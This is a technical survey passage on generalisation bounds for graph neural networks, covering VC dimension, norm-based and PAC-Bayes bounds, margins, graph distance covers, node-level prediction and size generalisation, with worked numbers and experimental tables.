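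The graphs grow very fast with b. For three bits they have 28, 34 and 30 nodes, counting leaves, which is about the size of the average molecule in common chemistry datasets. For eight bits they have between about 17,000 and 25,000 nodes, for 16 bits more than a billion, and for 32 bits more than 4 × 10¹⁸. The theorem therefore concerns arbitrarily large graphs, and it does not show that an extra bit of precision lets a network fit one more graph of ordinary size.

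### Why a feedforward network cannot do this

As the weight w increases from 0 to 8, the output for graph C rises to 1 and falls back to 0 four times, reaching 1 at w = 1, 3, 5 and 7. With b digits, the graph for the ones digit produces 2^(b−1) such bumps, one for each hub. A larger graph can therefore make the output switch between labels more often, although the network still has only one adjustable weight.

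In a feedforward ReLU network, the architecture alone limits how many times an input's label can change as a weight varies, and a region-counting argument uses this limit to show that the VC dimension is finite. Graph networks have no such limit unless the graphs are restricted in some way.

Daniëls and Geerts also show that a graph network with a sine activation and a single parameter has infinite VC dimension. They store the labels as base-4 digits of the weight, which are all 0 or 1. A node with 4^j − 1 neighbours multiplies the weight by 4^j, because its own feature is counted too, and the sine shows whether the j-th digit is 1. The other nodes in the graph have so many neighbours that their sines are exactly zero. César Bravo and co-authors proved in 2024 that networks with one feature per node and a smooth non-polynomial activation can imitate colour refinement on graphs of every size,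 but the sine example shows that having so few features does not guarantee such networks a finite VC dimension.

### Graphs with a limited number of colours

The graphs in these constructions have a great many colours as well as a great many nodes. Morris and colleagues prove that the VC dimension is finite if no graph has more than u colours, even if the graphs have any number of nodes and the weights and features are real numbers. For an activation with p linear pieces, it is at most of order

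LW log(puW).

For piecewise-constant activations, such as thresholds, the factor L disappears. For piecewise-polynomial activations of higher degree q, the bound gains a term L²W log q. The proof adapts the layer-by-layer region counting used for feedforward networks.

1. Write out the computation on one graph as a feedforward network, with a separate copy of the units for every node. The copies share their weights, so the number of weights does not change.
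2. Count the regions of weight space as for any feedforward network. More nodes mean more polynomials, but their number affects the VC bound only through its logarithm.
3. Merge all nodes of the same colour, since they always have the same features. At most u copies of each unit remain, so u replaces the number of nodes in the bound.

If every node of a graph has the same number of neighbours and the nodes have no features, the graph has only one colour, whatever its size. A class of such graphs can still contain infinitely many distinguishable graphs, because rings and larger graphs with three neighbours per node differ from each other. For such a class, the earlier bound m is infinite, but this bound is finite.

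The log u in the upper bound is necessary. For b bits, Morris and colleagues use networks with a fixed number of weights and layers, and graphs whose number of colours, u, is exponential in b. The VC dimension is b, so it is proportional to log u.

For a ReLU network with N = 64, L = 5 and at most u = 30 colours per graph, the explicit inequality in the proof limits the VC dimension to about 3.8 million. Raising u to 1,000 increases the limit only to 4.6 million. A graph network with W weights of b bits also has at most 2^(Wb) weight settings, so its VC dimension is at most Wb for graphs of any size. With 41,345 weights of 32 bits each, this limit is 1.3 million. The 30-colour bound is smaller only if the weights have more than about 91 bits.

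Both limits are too large to be useful for typical datasets. With 32-bit weights, the finite-class bound requires about 183 million graphs for ε = 0.05, while the largest dataset in the experiments below has 27,770. Vasileiou and colleagues note that a VC bound is informative only when the examples far outnumber the VC dimension. In August 2026, *Unifying Graph Neural Networks Through a Common Layer Equation* still listed the generalisation of trained graph networks as an open question, because existing bounds are often vacuous and do not show which properties of graphs determine the error on new data.

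### Smooth activations and older bounds

Scarselli, Tsoi and Hagenbuchner (2018) gave the first VC bounds for graph networks in *The Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension of graph and recursive neural networks*. They studied an older type of graph network and found bounds similar to those for recurrent networks, which process sequences and also reuse their weights. D'Inverno, Bianchini and Scarselli (2025) extended the analysis to modern graph networks with smooth activations such as the sigmoid, in *VC dimension of Graph Neural Networks with Pfaffian activation functions*. The table gives the order of the upper bounds.

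| Source | Activation | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Scarselli and colleagues | Polynomial | W log V |
| Scarselli and colleagues | Piecewise polynomial | W²V log V |
| Scarselli and colleagues | Sigmoid, tanh, arctan | W⁴V² |
| Morris and colleagues | Piecewise linear | LW log(puW) |
| D'Inverno and colleagues | Sigmoid, tanh, arctan | W⁴V² or W⁴u² |

For smooth activations, the proofs write out the computation for every node, then apply Karpinski and Macintyre's method to the result. The largest term in the bound is W²H², where H is the number of units in the written-out computation. Since H is about LVN, where V is the number of nodes, doubling V roughly quadruples the bound. Merging nodes of the same colour replaces V by a number of colours, which D'Inverno and colleagues count over all rounds of colour refinement.

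For the network with 64 features and five layers, and graphs of 30 nodes, W²H² is about 1.6 × 10¹⁷, or more than 40 billion times the limit for ReLU. This does not show that sigmoid graph networks generalise worse, because D'Inverno and colleagues prove no lower bounds, and they attribute the size of their upper bounds to the limits of current mathematics. The bounds grow at the same rate in W as the bound for feedforward sigmoid networks, which is of order W⁴, so the graph structure adds only the factor V² or u².

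### What the experiments found

Morris and colleagues trained graph networks on six datasets of proteins and molecules, using 90 per cent of each dataset for training and the rest for testing. In the first experiment the networks had five layers, and the number of features per node varied. On ENZYMES, whose graphs belong to six classes, the average accuracies in per cent were:

| Features per node | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Gap |
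|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 31.0 | 25.3 | 5.7 |
| 16 | 76.8 | 41.7 | 35.1 |
| 256 | 98.2 | 54.7 | 43.5 |
| 1,024 | 99.8 | 54.3 | 45.5 |

The gap grew with the number of parameters, as the bound suggests. But increasing the number of features from 256 to 1,024, which multiplies the number of weights in most layers by 16, hardly changed the gap because the networks already fitted nearly all the training data. Test accuracy roughly doubled from the smallest network to the largest, and it was higher with 1,024 features than with four on all six datasets. Choosing a network by the VC bound would therefore have meant picking a worse one.

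In the second experiment, the networks had 64 features and between zero and six layers. Morris and colleagues compared the gap with the number of graphs in the dataset that colour refinement distinguishes after the same number of rounds. On MUTAGENICITY, a set of 4,337 molecules, the two levelled off together:

| Layers | Distinguishable graphs | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,819 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 3,624 | 8.9 |
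| 2 | 4,239 | 14.4 |
| 3 | 4,317 | 16.6 |
| 4 | 4,317 | 16.4 |
| 6 | 4,317 | 15.6 |

Other datasets fit this pattern less well. On ENZYMES the number of distinguishable graphs stayed at 595 from one layer onwards, while the gap grew from 14 points with one layer to 37 with four. On MCF-7, a set of 27,770 molecules, that number rose from about 11,500 to 27,000, but the gap stayed near zero because the networks never fitted more than about 92 per cent of the training data. More layers also mean more weights, so even on MUTAGENICITY the experiment cannot separate the effect of the colours from the effect of the parameters.

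D'Inverno and colleagues measured the generalisation gap for networks with arctan and tanh activations on three datasets, varying the number of features from 8 to 128 and the number of layers from two to six. The gap tended to grow with both. They present this as consistent with their bounds, though an increase alone cannot confirm a growth rate as steep as W⁴.

The third experiment of Morris and colleagues was about bit length. They generated small trees in which the root has two children and every other node is a leaf attached to one of those children. There are 34 such trees with 70 nodes. They gave each tree a random label and tested whether a three-layer network could learn the labels. With four features per node, the networks got at most 75 per cent of the labels right for trees of 70 nodes. With 64 or 256 features they learned almost all the labels, and with 256 features this held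 even for trees of 90 nodes.

These networks all used 32-bit weights. Standard hardware makes it hard to vary the bit length, so Morris and colleagues varied the number of features instead. They justify this by noting that a matrix of long numbers can be written as a sum of matrices of shorter numbers, and that a wider layer can compute with the shorter matrices side by side and add the results. But a wider layer also has many more weights that training can adjust independently. The experiment therefore shows that wider networks can memorise more labels, as the parameter count alone would predict, but it does not test the theorem about bit length.

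Training with 16-bit weights was numerically unstable, and 64-bit weights made no clear difference, even though they double the limit Wb. The language models trained on random tokens also gained little capacity when the precision of their weights doubled.

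## Graph neural networks: weight norms, node degree and distances between graphs

The VC bounds for graph networks do not depend on the size of the weights. Norm bounds do, but for graph networks they also depend on the maximum degree Δ, the largest number of neighbours any node has. When a node adds the feature vectors of its neighbours, the sum can be Δ times as long as the longest of them, and this can happen again in every layer.

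### How the degree multiplies the scale

Garg, Jegelka and Jaakkola (2020), in *Generalization and Representational Limits of Graph Neural Networks*, study networks that give node v the new features

σ( M₁x_v + M₂ Σ h_u ).

Here x_v is the node's original feature vector, and the sum runs over the current features h_u of its neighbours, which start at zero. Every layer uses the same matrices M₁ and M₂. Let s₁ and s₂ be their spectral norms, and suppose that no original feature vector is longer than r. ReLU and tanh never lengthen a vector, so

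longest vector after a layer ≤ s₁r + Δs₂ × longest vector before it.

For a maximum degree of 4, three layers and r = s₁ = 1, this gives:

| s₂ | Δs₂ | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/8 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.75 |
| 1/4 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 21 |
| 2 | 8 | 1 | 9 | 73 |

Some graphs reach these limits. One example is a graph of five nodes with an edge between every pair, where each node has one feature equal to 1, the activation is ReLU and both weights are 1. Every node's feature is then 1 after the first layer, 5 after the second and 21 after the third. The number 21 is also the size of each node's computation tree, which consists of the node, its 4 neighbours and their 16 neighbours, counting repeats. After ten layers the feature would be 349,525.

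After L layers, the limit on the vectors' length is s₁rG, where G = ((Δs₂)^L − 1)/(Δs₂ − 1), or L if Δs₂ = 1. This limit stays small in deep networks only if Δs₂ is below 1. For a maximum degree of 4, s₂ must be below 1/4.

### Two norm bounds

Garg and colleagues bound the Rademacher complexity in three steps.

1. Their network classifies every node and averages the results. An average cannot match random labels better than its parts do on average, so it is enough to bound the complexity of classifying one computation tree per graph.
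2. A small change in the weights changes the output of a tree only a little. A finite list of weight matrices therefore yields a cover, as it did for feedforward networks with bounded weights. The logarithm of its size is at most 3N² times a logarithmic factor. The N² does not grow with depth or graph size because all layers and nodes share the same weights.
3. Dudley's inequality turns the cover into the bound

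𝓡 ≤ 4/(γn) + (24 N s₃ Z / (γ√n)) · √(3 ln Q),

where n is the number of training graphs, γ the margin and s₃ the norm of the final classifier's weights. Z limits the length of a node's final feature vector, and Q grows with n and G.

With tanh, no feature vector is longer than √N, so Z is at most s₁r + Δs₂√N. Higher powers of Δ appear only in Q, inside the logarithm. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the gap is then of the following order:

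| Δs₂ | Gap × γ√n |
|---|---|
| Below 1 | NΔ |
| Equal to 1 | NΔL |
| Above 1 | NΔ√(NL) |

Apart from the factor Δ, these bounds match the known ones for recurrent networks, which process sequences. *Theory of Graph Neural Networks* (2022) explains that they match because a sequence is a tree in which every node has one branch. The older VC bound for sigmoid graph networks gives a gap of order N³V/√n, which also grows with the number of nodes V. With ReLU, however, Z itself can grow like (Δs₂)^L.

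Liao, Urtasun and Zemel (2020), in *A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Generalization Bounds for Graph Neural Networks*, instead add random noise to the trained weights and use the PAC-Bayes theorem, as Neyshabur and colleagues did for feedforward networks. For the network above, when G is large, their gap is of order

(r/γ) · (s₁s₃G)^((L+2)/(L+1)) · L · √( N ln(LN) · (F₁² + F₂² + F₃²) / n ),

where F₁, F₂ and F₃ are the Frobenius norms of M₁, M₂ and the output matrix. Liao and colleagues use Δ + 1 in place of Δ, to allow for networks that count each node among its own neighbours.

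Liao and colleagues describe their bound as tighter in the width, because it contains √(N ln N) where the earlier one has N√(ln N). But the Frobenius norms can also grow like √N, which cancels the advantage. The table shows both bounds on the gap, using their constants, for three layers, maximum degree 4, width 64, two classes and 10,000 graphs. All spectral norms and r are 1, and γ is 0.5.

| Weight matrices | Activation | Garg and colleagues | Liao and colleagues |
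|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal | ReLU | 71,000 | 59,000 |
| Orthogonal | tanh | 18,000 | 59,000 |
| Rank one | ReLU | 71,000 | 9,000 |
| Rank one | tanh | 18,000 | 9,000 |

Every value is vacuous, and even the smallest would need about 3 × 10¹⁴ graphs to fall to 0.05. This network has only 8,320 weights, so with 32 bits per weight the finite-class bound on the gap is 3.0. That is also vacuous, but it is thousands of times smaller and does not depend on the degree. With ten layers, the bound of Garg and colleagues rises only to 23,000 for tanh, but to about 8 billion for ReLU.

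Liao and colleagues computed both bounds for trained networks of width 128. With three message-passing layers, the results were:

| Dataset | Maximum degree | Garg and colleagues | Liao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| PROTEINS | 25 | 3 × 10¹⁰ | 4 × 10⁹ |
| IMDB-MULTI | 88 | 1 × 10¹³ | 2 × 10¹² |
| COLLAB | 491 | 7 × 10¹⁷ | 3 × 10¹⁷ |

The trained networks had Δs₂ above 1, the unfavourable case, on every dataset. They also applied tanh to the messages, which limits message size regardless of node degree, but neither computed bound uses this limit.

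### Replacing the maximum degree

Many graph networks scale the messages before adding them. A graph convolutional network divides the message from u to v by √(d_u d_v), where d_u and d_v are one more than the number of neighbours of u and v. For these networks, the bound of Liao and colleagues is the feedforward bound of Neyshabur and colleagues times (Δ+1)^(L/2), where Δ is the maximum degree and L is the number of layers. With maximum degree 4 and three layers, this factor is about 11, so the same guarantee requires 125 times as many graphs as it would for a feedforward network with the same weights. On graphs without edges, the factor is 1 and the two bounds are equal.

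The factor comes from tracking the length of the longest node vector through the layers. If all nodes have the same number of neighbours, the scaled messages form an average, which cannot be longer than the longest message. The sum can exceed that length only at a node whose neighbours have few connections.

Vasileiou and colleagues describe later bounds that avoid the exponential dependence on the maximum degree. Haotian Ju and co-authors replaced the degree with the spectral norm of the matrix that combines neighbours' features. For a star with four leaves and unscaled sums, this norm is 2, so three layers contribute a factor of 8 instead of 64. If every node has four neighbours, the norm is 4, the same as the degree, so the factor stays at 64. Their bound also contains the spectral norm of the matrix of all node features, which can grow like √V when the nodes have similar features.

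### Margins and more expressive networks

Some graph networks can distinguish more graphs than colour refinement can, for instance because each node also receives a count of the triangles that contain it. These networks often predict better in practice, even though the VC results in the previous section give them a weaker worst-case guarantee. Franks, Morris and colleagues (2024), in *Weisfeiler-Leman at the margin*, offer an explanation based on margins.

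A graph network turns each graph into a vector, and a linear classifier separates the vectors of the two classes. Suppose that all vectors lie in a ball of radius r, and that the smallest convex regions containing the two classes are at least 2λ apart. Noga Alon and co-authors proved in 2021 that the VC dimension of classifiers restricted to such data is of order r²/λ², as in the margin bound for linear classifiers in the first section. The restriction matters because these classifiers give no label to points that would violate the margin, and only sets whose points are all labelled count towards the VC dimension.

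Franks and colleagues prove the same order for sufficiently wide graph networks and for versions that also use subgraph information. They prove the matching lower bound for r²/λ² up to the number of nodes V.

More expressive features therefore help if they increase the margin by a larger factor than the radius. Colour refinement gives a ring of six nodes and two separate triangles the same vector, so the margin between them is zero. If the network sums the number of triangles containing each node, the ring gets 0 and the two triangles get 6. The margin and radius are then both 3, so r²/λ² is 1.

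An irrelevant feature has the opposite effect. If one coordinate is −1 for one class and +1 for the other, r²/λ² is 1. Adding a second coordinate that ranges from −10 to 10 regardless of class leaves λ at 1 but raises r²/λ² to 101. The network can now distinguish more graphs, but the guarantee is about a hundred times weaker.

Being able to distinguish graphs does not guarantee generalisation. Franks and colleagues construct data on which colour refinement distinguishes every pair of graphs with different labels, but no classifier beats guessing outside the training set. They also prove that gradient flow, an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps, moves the weights towards the solution with the largest margin. Vasileiou and colleagues point out that this analysis covers only data that a linear classifier can separate.

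### Distances between graphs

A graph network with weights of limited size gives similar outputs for similar graphs, so a bound can count groups of similar graphs instead of single graphs. These groups form a cover of the inputs, whereas the earlier covers were of the set of networks. The VC bounds take no account of how similar two non-identical graphs are.

Suppose the possible inputs, together with their labels, fall into K groups, and the loss of the trained network varies by at most c within each group. If the loss lies between 0 and 1, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

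|R − R̂| ≤ c + √( (2K ln 2 + 2 ln(1/δ)) / n ).

The second term accounts for the difference between each group's share of the training set and its true probability. Larger groups reduce K but increase c.

In 2023 Ron Levie applied this idea to graphs of every size, using the cut distance. This distance is the most that two graphs, when best aligned, differ in the density of edges between any two sets of nodes. A similar term compares the node features. Levie proved that, for any ε > 0, every graph lies within distance ε of one of finitely many representatives. The proof treats graphs as special cases of graphons, functions on a square that give the density of edges between any two positions.

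The networks must divide each sum over neighbours by V, which also removes the degree factor because a node has fewer than V neighbours. The guarantee holds for every distribution of graphs, but the number of representatives can be as large as 2^(k²), where k is slightly more than 2^(2/ε²). For ε = 0.5, that bound is about 2^66,000, and the theorem requires more than 2^132,000 training graphs.

Antonis Vasileiou and co-authors obtained much smaller covers in 2024 by considering only graphs with exactly V nodes. Their tree distance matches the nodes of two graphs, allowing fractional matches, and measures how much the edges differ under that matching. It is zero when colour refinement cannot distinguish the graphs. If colour refinement separates these graphs into m classes, then for every whole number k, at most m/(k+1) representatives are enough to have one within distance 4k of every graph.

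The gain from the cover has to make up for larger constants. For graphs without node features, the bound from the cover requires about 4m ln 2 / ((k+1)ε²) examples plus the term c, while the finite-class bound requires about m ln 2 / (2ε²). The cover is better only if k is above 7, which means a distance of more than 28. In a graph with ten nodes, adding 14 of the 45 possible edges moves the graph by 28. For the cover to help, the network would have to treat graphs that differ this much almost alike.

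For some restricted families of graphs, the number of representatives falls exponentially as the distance increases. Vasileiou and colleagues, whose survey shares three authors with this work, report that the bounds came close to the test errors on several datasets, but they describe most bounds for graph networks as vacuous.

Sohir Maskey and co-authors assumed more about the data. Each graph is a random sample from one of a few graphons, and the graphon determines the label. Part of their bound shrinks as the graphs get larger, because a large sample resembles its graphon more closely. Another part grows like 2^T for T graphons. With 10,000 graphs and a loss of at most 1, this part alone allows a typical gap of 0.10 for five graphons and 0.57 for ten.

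### Predicting nodes of a single graph

Many applications have only one graph, such as a social network, and the task is to predict the labels of its remaining nodes from n labelled ones. The examples are not independent, because neighbouring nodes exchange features. Some bounds treat each node's computation tree as an independent example, but Vasileiou and colleagues note that this does not match the usual setting.

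The alternative is transductive learning, in which the graph, its features and its labels are fixed, and only the choice of which n nodes have known labels is random. The aim is to bound the difference between the error on the unlabelled nodes and the error on the labelled ones.

Pascal Esser and co-authors proved in 2021 that VC bounds are trivial in this setting, according to *Different Statistical Perspectives for Understanding Generalisation in Graph Neural Networks* (Ayday, Sabanayagam and Ghoshdastidar, 2026). For example, a class of wide networks that can label all V nodes in every way has VC dimension V. The number of labelled nodes is always smaller than V, so the bound gives no useful limit on the error.

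Esser and co-authors therefore used a version of Rademacher complexity in which each node receives a random label of −1 or +1, or no label. For a network with L layers, their bound depends on powers, up to the L-th, of the largest row sum of S, the matrix that combines the neighbours' features. If S adds up the features of a node and its neighbours, this sum is Δ + 1, where Δ is the maximum degree, so a maximum degree of 4 and three layers give a factor of 5³ = 125. If S averages the features, the factor is 1.

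More labels do not automatically improve the bound. One of its terms contains V²/(n(V − n)), which is about 21 when 5 per cent of the nodes have labels and is never below 4. This term is small only if the network's biases are small.

Saurabh Verma and Zhi-Li Zhang bounded the generalisation gap for one-layer networks using the stability of training, meaning how little the result changes when one example is removed. Their bound contains λ^(2T), where T is now the number of training steps and λ is the largest absolute eigenvalue of the matrix that combines the features. Liao and colleagues point out that for one common unscaled matrix, λ is at least the maximum degree. If the maximum degree is 4, the factor is at least 10¹² after ten steps, whereas it stays at 1 if the matrix is scaled so that λ equals 1.

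In a May 2026 review, Ayday and colleagues argue that uniform bounds are loose because they ignore training. Such bounds do not explain why many graph networks get worse with more layers, or why some do well only when connected nodes tend to have the same label. A linear network gives a simple explanation of why adding layers can hurt. Repeatedly averaging over neighbours makes all nodes of a connected graph nearly alike, so the network cannot fit the labels, even though its norm bound stays small. Researchers study trained networks more directly by assuming infinite width or a specific random model of the graph, which gives more precise results under narrower conditions.

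### Larger graphs than those in training

All the bounds above for labelling whole graphs assume that new graphs come from the same distribution as the training graphs. Training a network on small molecules and then using it on large ones violates this assumption. According to Vasileiou and colleagues, there is much less theory for this case, and it is not clear how to define the generalisation gap.

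Gilad Yehudai and co-authors studied generalisation to larger graphs in 2021 by looking at the patterns of neighbours around each node. If large graphs contain patterns that are absent from the training graphs, some networks fit the training set perfectly and fail on the large graphs. Suppose no training node has more than four neighbours. Adding w · ReLU(number of neighbours − 4) to a network's output at each node changes nothing on the training graphs, but changes the output by 6w at a node with ten neighbours. Limiting the size of w limits this error but does not remove it.

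If the large graphs contain no new patterns, node predictions carry over to them. For example, without node features, all nodes of all rings have the same colour, so a network gives them the same label. A network that labels the nodes of one triangle correctly is then right on rings of any size, provided the correct label is the same for all their nodes.

Levie's cover implies a more general guarantee for networks that divide their sums by V. Suppose the outputs of both the network and the true function change by at most K times the cut distance between graphs, which limits on the weights ensure for the network. If the network is within η of the true function on a finite set of training graphs, and every graph is within cut distance ε of one of them, then the network's error is at most η + 2Kε on every graph, however large. A finite training set and bounded weights are therefore enough in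 principle, but the known covers are far too large to use as training sets.

The cut distance is also a poor measure for sparse graphs such as molecules. A graph of 1,000 nodes with at most four neighbours each has an edge density of at most 0.004. Its cut distance from the same graph with the edges removed is therefore at most 0.004, so a network with a moderate K can hardly use the edges. Thien Le and Stefanie Jegelka addressed sparse graphs in 2023 with graphops, a more general kind of limit than graphons.
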